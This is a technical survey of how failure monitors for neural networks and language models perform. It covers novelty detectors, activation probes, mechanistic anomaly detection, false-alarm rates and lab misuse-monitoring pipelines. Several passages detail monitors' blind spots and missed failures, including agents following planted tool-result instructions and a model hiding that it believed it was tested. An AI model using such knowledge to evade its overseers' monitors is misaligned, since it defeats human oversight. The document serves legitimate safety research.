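Most of the detectors described so far were good at recognising inputs that came from an unfamiliar source or that someone had altered, but a monitor for unreliable behaviour has to recognise wrong outputs. If it measures only how unusual an input is, it rejects answers to unusual inputs even when they are correct, and it misses wrong answers to ordinary inputs.

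### A perfect novelty detector still misses errors

Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating a perfect novelty detector, one that flags every unusual image and no ordinary ones. They could do this because they knew which images were unusual. They took classifiers for three collections of small images and tested each on nine sets of unusual images. These sets contained objects of classes the classifier had never learned, copies of test images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and copies altered to cause errors. With two network architectures, the 27 datasets gave 54 tests.

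A classifier is always wrong about a class it never learned, so unknown classes are the best case for such a detector. In the median test with unknown classes, the detector still missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also got some ordinary images wrong. On altered and doctored images, the detector missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers.

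For example, suppose the classifier whose accuracy fell as its images got brighter processes 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 strongly brightened ones. At the accuracies Guérin and colleagues measured, it would make 630 errors on the ordinary images and 4,480 on the brightened ones. A perfect detector of brightened images would flag all 10,000 of them, catching 88 percent of the classifier's errors but also discarding 5,520 correct answers.

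These figures also depend heavily on how common unusual inputs are. If the same classifier processes 10,000 images and 100 of them show unknown classes, it makes 100 errors on those and about 624 on the rest. The perfect detector then catches 14 percent of the errors. Benchmarks for novelty detection often contain about as many unusual inputs as ordinary ones, which makes a novelty detector look much more useful for catching errors than it would be where unusual inputs are rare.

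Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the goal is to catch errors or unusual inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, two that read activations and four that use the classifier's outputs. One of the activation monitors draws boxes around the training activations and flags any input whose activations fall outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but was not notably better than the others at recognising unusual images. Someone who chose a monitor by its score on unusual images could therefore have passed over this one.

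In a more practical test, Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector to draw a box around the runway in simulated views from a landing aircraft. It made errors on about 20 percent of the 2,212 test images. They tried three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range the system was designed for. The second checks four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges. The third draws boxes around the activations of correct training detections, much like the monitor just described. The percentages below are calculated from their results.

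| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight position | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Activations | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give about 20 percent in the last column. The position and image monitors do barely better, so unusual conditions were only weakly related to error on these images. The activation monitor still misses four errors in five, but it does clearly better than the other two, which is evidence that activations contain some information about failure beyond how unusual the input is.

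The activation monitor lost its advantage when Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images. The object detector then failed on 82 percent of them. The image monitor rejected every image, which is reasonable when so few outputs are right. The activation monitor flagged only 6 percent of the wrong outputs and 46 percent of the correct ones, so reversing its flags would have given better results. A likely reason is that it checks the activations behind each box the object detector draws. If noise makes the object detector miss the runway altogether, there may be no box to check, and the monitor would then miss the error.

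### Plain confidence is hard to beat

Geometric scores also have to be compared with the simplest warning available from a classifier, its softmax score. In the tests by Janiak and colleagues, nearest-neighbour distance was usually better than softmax at recognising unfamiliar images, but the results were different for catching errors.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared scores from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other. They used six image collections, including tissue samples and photographs from wildlife cameras. For their metric, they reject the most suspicious answers first, record the error rate among the answers that remain, and average that rate over all cut-offs. With four answers, one of them wrong, the result is 0.06 if the wrong answer is the most suspicious and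 0.52 if it is the least suspicious. Lower is better, and both a better score and a more accurate classifier reduce the value.

Here are their results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with the metric in percent.

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Subclasses left out of training | 7.0 | 15.8 |
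| Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| Unknown classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

Mahalanobis distance was better for two of the three sets of unknown classes and worse everywhere else. When subclasses were left out of training, such as a kind of tree that the classifier should still recognise as a tree, the value for Mahalanobis distance was more than twice as high. The pattern was similar on the other collections. Jaeger and colleagues found that no published method they tested beat softmax across the whole range of failures. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) came to the same conclusion for medical images, and the methods it compared included scores based on intermediate activations. It also warns that success at novelty detection is a poor guide to success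 at catching errors.

There is a plausible geometric explanation. A blurry photo of a cat that the classifier labels a dog probably has an activation between those of cats and dogs, where there may be plenty of training examples nearby. Its distance from normal data is then small, but its top two classes have similar softmax probabilities, which warns of a possible error. An object of an unknown class may have an activation that is far from all the training activations but deep inside the region for one class, in which case distance is the better warning.

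Jaeger and colleagues tested only one distance score, so LID or a nearest-neighbour score might do better. But their results give a reason to distrust some reported improvements over softmax. A very confident classifier produces many probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, and softmax then can't rank those answers. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, softmax's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.859 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.949 at 64-bit precision. A geometric score with an AUROC of 0.90 would therefore beat softmax only at 32-bit precision.

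### Looking for missing features

A monitor could check whether an activation contains what the model needs for its answer, rather than whether the activation is unusual. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried this with a vision transformer that locates the four corners of a runway. They learned a dictionary of 512 directions, which they call atoms, from the model's activations, and approximated each activation as a combination of at most eight atoms. Some atoms respond to runway edges or threshold markings, and others to the colours or textures of a particular image source.

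The researchers separated the two kinds without hand labelling by comparing how often each atom appears in images from four sources: two flight or landscape simulators and two satellite services. They call the half whose rates varied least across the sources "contentful" and the rest "stylistic". The model's final step placed 82 percent of its effective weight on contentful atoms. A version trained from scratch had a similar share, 80 percent, but much larger errors, so a high share does not make a model accurate.

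The monitor computes the probability that the necessary features are present:

$$\hat p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\ \beta_j \ge 0.$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if atom $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The weights can't be negative, so an active atom can only make the monitor more likely to accept the answer. Suppose $b=-4$ and two atoms have weights of 3 and 2. The probability is 0.73 with both atoms active, 0.27 with only the first active and 0.02 with neither. Unlike a distance, this score doesn't rise just because the sky has an odd colour. An engineer can also use it to see which features are missing.

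With 34 of the 512 atoms, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. But the bad cases in this test were crops of images with all four corners of the runway outside the frame. The monitor can therefore detect whether the corners are in the picture, which is useful but much easier than detecting whether the model has located them correctly. Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The median error on ordinary test images was 1.9 pixels, so many of these images must have had errors near or above that limit, yet the test counted them all as good cases. Fitting the weights also required examples of both good and bad cases, so the method loses the advantage of learning from normal data alone.

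The approach would not help with the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. That agent relies on platforms, obstacles and perhaps the wall at the right-hand end, all of which are still present when the coin has moved. The monitor would detect everything the agent uses and raise no warning. To catch this failure, a monitor would need to detect something the agent does not use, and the agent's activations may contain no sign of it.

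### No score can recover what the model has discarded

Let $h(x)$ be the activation for input $x$ and $s$ any score computed from it. If two inputs have the same activation, they must have the same score:

$$h(x) = h(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad s(h(x)) = s(h(x')).$$

If two inputs produce the same activation, they get the same score, whether that score is a distance, an LID estimate or the output of a probe trained on a million labels. No threshold on the score can then separate an input the model gets right from one it gets wrong, which can happen when the right answer depends on something the activation leaves out.

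Real inputs rarely give exactly the same activation, but a group of failures can still have the same distribution of activations as good cases. Suppose a share $q$ of all failures is hidden in this way, and a monitor recognises all the others perfectly. The best possible AUROC is then $1 - q/2$, because a hidden failure ranks above a good case only half the time. With $q = 0.1$, the AUROC can be as high as 0.95. Yet to catch 95 percent of failures, the monitor has to catch half of the hidden ones, which means flagging half of the good cases too. No score can therefore bring FPR@95 below 50 percent.

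The choice of layer matters because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so later layers can't recover a distinction that one layer drops. (In a language model this applies to all tokens together, because one token can still pick up information from another.) *CORE* (2026) points to such a loss at the last step of a classifier, which multiplies the final activation by a matrix of weights. Any part of the activation that the matrix sends to zero doesn't affect the class scores, so a monitor of confidence can't use it. A score computed from the activation itself can, but in *CORE*'s benchmarks such scores varied more between types of network than scores based on outputs did.

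Even when the activations retain the relevant information, a distance may not pick it up. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that only a few directions usually help to distinguish a given kind of unfamiliar input, and that normal data alone don't show which ones. For example, if activations have 1,024 independent, normally distributed coordinates of variance 1, and a failure shifts one of them by three standard deviations, a probe that reads that coordinate has an AUROC of 0.98. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums the squared deviations of all the coordinates with equal weight, so it averages 1,024 for normal inputs, with a standard deviation of 45. The shift adds only 9 on average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56.

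### Does the agent represent the coin?

Both problems seem to occur in CoinRun. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in the usual way and tested it on 1,000 levels with misplaced coins. At every time step, a monitor could hand control to a second agent that had learned to find coins anywhere. A good monitor would switch agents when the misplaced coin comes into view, before the first agent runs past it.

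The researchers first used the agent's uncertainty about which action to take to decide when it should ask for help. This improved the results, but most requests came after the agent had already made its mistake, when it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. They next tried a geometric monitor called Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal data into the smallest possible sphere and scores new data by their distance from the centre. It worked better on the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer than on raw images. Its requests were spread through the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no connection between them and the appearance of the coin.

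Using any of the monitors to request help did better than never getting help. But for the same amount of help, handing over control at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did better than all the uncertainty scores and about as well as Deep SVDD. Much of the benefit therefore came from having the expert in control for part of the run, regardless of when.

Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on levels with misplaced coins to see how much better a monitor could do. This would be impossible in real use, where nobody knows the new conditions in advance. One controller saw the raw image, and the other saw only the agent's second-to-last layer. Both did far better than any earlier method, but they learned different strategies.

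| What the controller sees | Requests while the coin is visible | Requests while it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The image controller requests help when the coin is in view. The activation controller requests help mostly near ledges, where coins often lie in these levels, and its requests do not seem to depend on the coin's actual position. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's activations do not represent the coin. This makes sense because the coin was always next to the wall during training, so an agent that could recognise the wall gained nothing from also recognising the coin.

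The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. The activation controller may have settled on ledges because that strategy was easy to learn and worked well, even if the activations held some weak information about the coin. Its request rate also differs between the two columns, so the activations must contain something that varies with the coin's visibility, such as how far along the level the agent is. A more direct test would be to train a probe to predict the coin's position from the activations, including those of earlier layers. The coin's pixels enter the network at the first layer, and these experiments don't show where the information is lost.

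The other problem is that an input can contain information a distance score can't use. The raw images contain the coin, and the trained controller found it, but Deep SVDD on the same images barely did better than the uncertainty scores. The coin covers only a few pixels, while the background, the ground and the enemies vary from level to level. A score with no information about the coin's importance therefore gives it little weight.

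Later work suggests the difficulty is not limited to CoinRun. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when a weaker agent should call an expert, across 19 environments that include grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. The methods could use the weaker agent's internal activations. No method was consistently the best, and a large gap remained between them and a controller trained on the test conditions. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the methods considering only simple decision rules. If they are right, more flexible rules might close some of the gap, at least where the agent's activations still contain the relevant information.

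### A switch between rules may be visible

Wrong rules might still be detectable, because two rules that give the same answers may use different internal steps. For instance, a model could calculate a sum or guess it from the last digit. A monitor that recognises the intended steps could then raise an alarm when the model starts using others, even without identifying the other rule. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed this approach in 2022 under the name mechanistic anomaly detection.

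Johnston and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to follow two rules. They fine-tuned the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that mention a character, such as whether Alice thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The models learned to answer correctly for Alice, but for Bob they learned to use a faulty heuristic that still sometimes gives the right answer. The researchers trained the detector only on easy questions about Alice, then tested whether it could tell Alice questions from Bob questions among the hard ones.

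EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, reports that a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 in an earlier version of the experiment. But every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston and colleagues replaced Alice and Bob with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples use four of the Alice-like names and come from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test examples use the other twelve names of each kind and come from the hardest quarter. Since every name in the test is new to the detector, it can no longer succeed by spotting an unfamiliar name. Detection got worse on most sets of questions, in several cases by a lot, which suggests that the old detectors had relied on the name.

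On the new data, quantum entropy had the best average AUROC, at 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. This score extends Mahalanobis distance by using directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. It needs a batch of unlabelled test examples that includes Bob questions, which isn't available to a monitor that has to detect the first failure as it happens. The local outlier factor, which needs only the trusted examples, averaged 0.846 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama.

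The results behind these averages differ greatly between subjects. An asterisk marks cases where the model had not properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names.

| Questions | Quantum entropy, Mistral | Quantum entropy, Llama | Local outlier factor, Mistral | Local outlier factor, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
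| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Modular addition | 1.000* | 1.000 | 0.999* | 1.000 |
| Squaring | no result | 1.000 | no result | 0.915 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.000 | 0.622* | 0.846 | 0.583* |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.814 | 0.571* | 0.513 | 0.558* |
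| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386* | 0.619 | 0.572* |

Detection is nearly perfect in arithmetic and unreliable elsewhere. The science questions and the city populations were an unfair test, because the right answer to Alice's questions was always or almost always "true" among the easy examples and "false" among the hard ones. The detectors for Mistral still did well on city populations, but this shift in the answers may have contributed to the poor results for Llama there. The shift doesn't explain the poor results on sentiment for Llama, which had learned both ways of answering. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may help as weak detectors where little is at stake.

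Llama's lower average is at most weak evidence that detection gets harder on better models. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded the cases in which a model had not learned two behaviours, but the reported averages match the table only if those cases are included. Without them, quantum entropy averages 0.928 on Mistral and 0.904 on Llama, and the local outlier factor averages 0.827 on Mistral and 0.843 on Llama. Most of the difference between the models came from tests where there was little or nothing for the detector to find in Llama. However, five of the seven remaining tests on Llama are arithmetic, so its average is little evidence about other subjects.

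### Rule or name?

The detectors worked about as well when Bob's heuristic gave the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. For quantum entropy on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob would agree and 0.964 where they would not. This is consistent with the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection, that a monitor could detect a faulty rule while its answers are still correct and give a warning before any harm is done, which would be impossible by checking the answers alone.

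The detectors might instead be recognising which group a name belongs to. The model has to learn this distinction to choose a rule, so its activations probably contain it whether or not they also reflect the rule. The modular addition results support this explanation, because the detectors separated the two groups almost perfectly even though Mistral had not learned to answer differently for them. A useful control would be to fine-tune a model to distinguish the names for some other purpose while answering correctly for all of them. If a detector still flagged the Bob-like names, it would be responding to the names.

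Trying several distance scores does not solve the problem, because where one fails the others usually fail too. Across subjects and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Johnston and colleagues also found that the detectors mostly succeeded when the Alice and Bob activations were already far apart. No detector did well where the squared distance between the two groups' average activations was less than 1 percent of the total variance, and few did badly where it was more than 10 percent.

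Attribution patching, a different kind of measurement, added more. It estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" or "no" would change if one component's activation were replaced by its average, so it measures the activation's effect on the answer rather than how unusual the activation is. The AUROCs of a detector based on these effects had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.513, no better than chance, when applied to Mistral's activations, and 0.957 when applied to the estimated effects.

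EleutherAI suggests this could happen if the model works out both Alice's answer and Bob's for every question and chooses between them near the end. Most of its activations would then look much the same whichever answer it chose, but different ones would determine the output. This remains a conjecture. On average, the effects scored about the same as activations on Mistral (0.850 against 0.846) and worse on Llama (0.730 against 0.762). Simple ways of combining the two did not help either. The method also needs gradients, which take extra computation after the forward pass.

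The experiment is also easier than the coin problem. The fine-tuned language models have two rules, and the trusted examples come from the right one, so the detector has to detect a switch to the wrong one. The CoinRun agent follows the run-right rule even on the levels that would supply its trusted examples, so any monitor that compares its internal steps with those from training would find no change of rule when the coin moves.

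A builder could avoid this only by collecting trusted examples in which the intended rule and alternative rules give different answers, and checking that the model gets them right. The agent would fail that check, exposing the problem before a monitor is needed. The builder could then add the same examples to the training data, which is how Langosco and colleagues got their agent to go for the coin more often.

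## Changing domains and false alarms in real use

Developers set a monitor's alarm threshold before release, using the inputs they have at the time. Users then bring other subjects, longer texts and new tasks. The threshold keeps working only if normal inputs in these new settings score about as low as the earlier ones did. If most alarms are false, people stop responding to them.

### One threshold for three subjects

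Yeats and colleagues used a template to write questions and answers in three subjects: multiplying whole numbers, giving the year of a historical event, and counting how often a word appears in a sequence. They made answers wrong by adding a number to the right one, using larger numbers for more severe errors. They then recorded the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B as it processed the texts, and computed the hidden score, the matrix entropy and an attention score, which measures how strongly the model's attention step links each token to itself. These are the AUROCs for the most severe errors.

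| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

As with the models that Johnston and colleagues trained to follow two rules, detection is best in arithmetic. The pooled figure for the hidden score is also well below the average of the three subjects, which is 0.71. Suppose each subject supplies the same number of texts. Only a third of the pairs that AUROC compares then come from the same subject, and the rest compare a wrong answer in one subject with a right answer in another. If typical scores differ a lot between subjects, the subject alone determines which of the two scores higher, and the wrong answer comes out on top in half of these mixed pairs. The pooled AUROC should then be

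$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.71 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.5 = 0.57,$$

exactly as reported. The same calculation gives 0.56 for matrix entropy and 0.58 for the attention score, which is also close. Changing the subject therefore moves these scores much more than getting the answer wrong does. A separate threshold for each subject would help with multiplication, but the hidden score is close to guessing on counting even when nothing else is in the pool.

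The table also somewhat overstates how well a monitor would perform in use, because Yeats and colleagues report each AUROC at the layer that gave the best result. That layer differs between subjects, whereas a monitor in use needs its layer fixed in advance.

Their remedy is to compare each answer with altered copies of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the answer, run the six copies through the model, and compute

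$$f^*(H) = \frac{f(H) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $f(H)$ is the score of the original text, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the copies' scores. Suppose a right answer scores 2.0 and its copies average 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The normalized score is −3. If every score in another subject is 5 points higher, the normalized score is still −3, so the difference between subjects cancels out. With all subjects pooled, this raised the hidden score's AUROC on the mildest errors from 0.56 to 0.96, and the attention score's from 0.55 to 0.89.

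The method requires locating the answer in the text, and Yeats and colleagues suggest using a second language model for this. It also requires alterations that suit the question. For example, adding 2 to a year is easy, but there is no obvious list of small changes to make to an explanation of why a treaty failed.

More seriously, the AUROC of 0.96 could be much lower on the model's own mistakes, because the model did not make these errors itself. It probably would not have given an answer that someone altered by adding a number. When a model gets a date wrong on its own, the wrong date is the one to which it gave the highest probability. The altered copies may then be more unusual for the model than the error is, even if one of them is correct.

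### How many alarms are real

Failures are usually much rarer in use than in a benchmark, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a model gives 10,000 outputs, 100 of them are failures, and the monitor catches 95 of those. If it also flags 20 percent of the 9,900 good outputs, it raises 1,980 false alarms, and about 1 alarm in 22 is real. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent there are 198 false alarms, and about 1 in 3 is real. In general, if a share $p$ of outputs are failures, and the monitor catches a share $t$ of these and flags a share $f$ of the good outputs, then

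$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Here is that share when the monitor catches 95 percent of failures.

| Failures among outputs | 20% false alarms | 2% false alarms | 0.2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6% | 32% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 32% |

If failures become ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the same share of alarms real. Few of the geometric scores tested so far come near the values in the right-hand column. The nearest-neighbour score that Janiak and colleagues tested on unfamiliar images had an average FPR@95 of 40.1 percent. At that rate, if 1 image in 100 were unfamiliar, about 1 alarm in 43 would be real.

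These figures assume one check per output, but a monitor can check an agent many times during a long task, and each check can raise a false alarm. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that $n$ independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, produce at least one false alarm with probability $1 - 0.95^n$. This probability is 23 percent for five checks, 40 percent for ten and 64 percent for twenty. If false alarms tend to cluster in the same tasks, fewer tasks are affected.

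Gao tested trained probes on an agent whose tool results contained a planted instruction to do something harmful. The probes used the agent's activations to predict whether it would carry out the instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times. One probe ranked the attempts with an AUROC of 0.922. But at a threshold meant to raise a false alarm in at most 5 percent of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which an attempt went wrong. A few harmless attempts with very high scores can push the threshold above the scores of all the harmful ones while hardly changing the AUROC.

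Gao calls the evidence insufficient because the test had only 38 harmful cases, short of the planned minimum of 40. Still, a probe that caught 10 percent of such cases would have only about a 2 percent chance of missing all 38. Two other monitors in the same test had false alarm rates of 18.7 and 20.0 percent at thresholds meant to give 10 percent. Results were better for recognising high-stakes prompts and predicting refusals, where monitors that combined activations with text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 respectively. At thresholds meant to give 5 percent false alarms, these monitors caught 64 percent of high-stakes prompts and 72 percent of refusals.

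Setting a strict threshold also takes many independent normal cases. Suppose a builder sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ such cases. If 5 percent of all normal cases score above some level, the chance that none of the $m$ cases does is $0.95^m$, which first drops below 5 percent at $m = 59$. A builder who wants to be 95 percent sure of keeping false alarms within a 5 percent limit therefore needs at least 59 independent cases. A 1 percent limit requires 299. A thousand steps from a single task count as one case, because they are not independent. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent cases, and even a 10 percent limit requires 29, so the probe had no usable threshold despite an AUROC of 0.874.

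### A robot with a changed view

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, show how both problems affect one monitor. OpenVLA is an open model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Mahato and Ren ran it 100 times on five simulated tasks. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle lowered its success rate from 57 to 17 percent. They then trained a logistic regression on the activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Because this linear probe learns from labelled failures, it had more information than a geometric monitor, such as a neighbourhood score, would have.

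Within the failed runs with the rectangle, the probe separated the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. But because such steps are rare, the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.352. This area is roughly the average share of alarms that are right as the threshold drops. The AUROC also doesn't show how well the probe would work on new runs, because the test runs used the same starting positions and random seed as the training runs.

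When Mahato and Ren shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. When they changed the colours, the robot never failed in 100 runs, so the probe had no failures to detect. This is odd, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 runs with undisturbed images, and it raises some doubt about how the experiment recorded failures.

Mahato and Ren set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs. The probe then gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed run, even though warnings were active for only 2.6 percent of the steps. An operator who had to look at the robot after each warning would be interrupted an average of more than three times per run. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because undisturbed runs can fail too. But Mahato and Ren counted the warnings on the same runs they had used to set the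 threshold, so new runs could produce more.

### Long prompts at Google DeepMind

A change in the length of inputs can make a threshold as unreliable as a change in their subject can. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect cyberattack requests, which differ mainly in how they combine the scores of single tokens. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and set all the thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes on requests buried in large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

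| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten adjacent tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

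If 500 tokens of an attack score 10 each and the 899,500 tokens around them score −1 each, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for harmless code. Taking the highest score instead causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, false alarms occur on 0.1 percent of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59 percent of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

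Averaging over ten adjacent tokens and taking the highest average avoids most of both problems, because raising an alarm then takes a short passage rather than one odd token. Training on long prompts also works, but Kramár and colleagues found it cost 22 times as much. A neighbourhood score involves the same choice. A distance computed from averaged activations would presumably miss a short passage in a long text, and the distance of the most unusual token would keep rising as the text got longer.

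Kramár and colleagues also weighted false alarms heavily when they chose thresholds, because real attacks are very rare. The rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, compared with 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The probe they selected, which averages over ten adjacent tokens, flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, in a million prompts the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so 1 alarm in 78 would be real.

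Such a probe is practical because a language model then checks the 8 percent of prompts on which the probe is uncertain. One such combination cost about a fiftieth as much to run as the language model alone. The results got worse when more than a certain number of cases went to the language model, though Kramár and colleagues found that number by looking at the test results.

A geometric monitor could serve as the first stage of such a system even with a false-alarm rate of several percent, since each false alarm would only trigger a second check. But the second stage must be able to recognise the failure. A language model can judge whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, but it may be no better than the monitored model at judging whether an unfamiliar date is correct. The text alone may also not show which rule the monitored model followed to reach its answer.

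### What laboratories use

Google DeepMind drew on the findings of Kramár and colleagues for the misuse probes it runs on public versions of Gemini. According to *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic has developed a similar system, in which a probe that needs little compute runs first and a language model checks the suspicious cases. Anthropic's probes use activations from all layers and cover both the prompt and the reply, whereas Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and cover only the prompt. Both systems are designed to detect misuse by people, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

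OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its model's behaviour inside the company. Activation probes form the first layer. A model then reviews the flagged cases, followed by automated investigations and finally human review. OpenAI's monitoring therefore now covers activations as well as actions and written reasoning.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used a method that does not read activations directly. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which adds a short instruction after each reply for the model, Claude, to assess the safety of the conversation. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier may be wrong, so these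 figures measure agreement with it and not the share of all harmful conversations that the method flagged. The method adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives the declining value of written reasoning as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to work on monitoring activations. Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

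Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one such tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Like a geometric score, this method needs no labelled failures. A person or another model can read the descriptions, which makes them more useful for investigating an alarm than a distance or a dimension.

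The production monitors these laboratories describe are trained probes, language models that read text, and tools that put activations into words. They don't include neighbourhood scores or local dimension. This doesn't prove that such scores fail, since companies don't publish everything they try. For known kinds of misuse, experts can write labelled examples, so a trained probe is enough. For failures that nobody has listed, a geometric monitor's false alarms are harder to justify, because the builder can't measure how many failures it catches.

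*Rogue AI agents: is surface-level monitoring enough?* points out that companies using a closed model through a provider see the model's outputs and actions but generally not its activations, so they have to rely on the provider for this kind of monitoring.

### Keeping a monitor calibrated

The same model can also give slightly different activations for the same input when it processes more prompts at once or rounds its numbers differently. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under one such configuration and tested them under the others. A few verdicts changed, but the changes went equally in both directions and left the ranking intact. While the model was writing text, 2.8 percent of verdicts changed, nearly all of them where the model had written different words. Where the words were the same, at most 0.15 percent of verdicts changed.

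Replacing the model with a new version has a much larger effect. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless ones. They then updated the language model without changing the probes or thresholds. In 18 tests on 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a builder who checked only how well the probes ranked prompts would have missed these changes in the false-alarm rate.

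A uniform shift in scores can have this effect. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the share above the old threshold rises from 1 to 15 percent. If the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, the ranking does not change. Shire and Kim could predict most of the changes to within a factor of 1.5 from the mean and standard deviation of the new scores on harmless prompts alone.

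The builder can easily repair a probe by storing the harmless prompts used to set its threshold, running them through the new model and setting the threshold again. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels. Translating the new model's activations back into the old model's coordinates worked less well. It preserved the AUROC, but with one of the two translation methods the false-alarm rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests.

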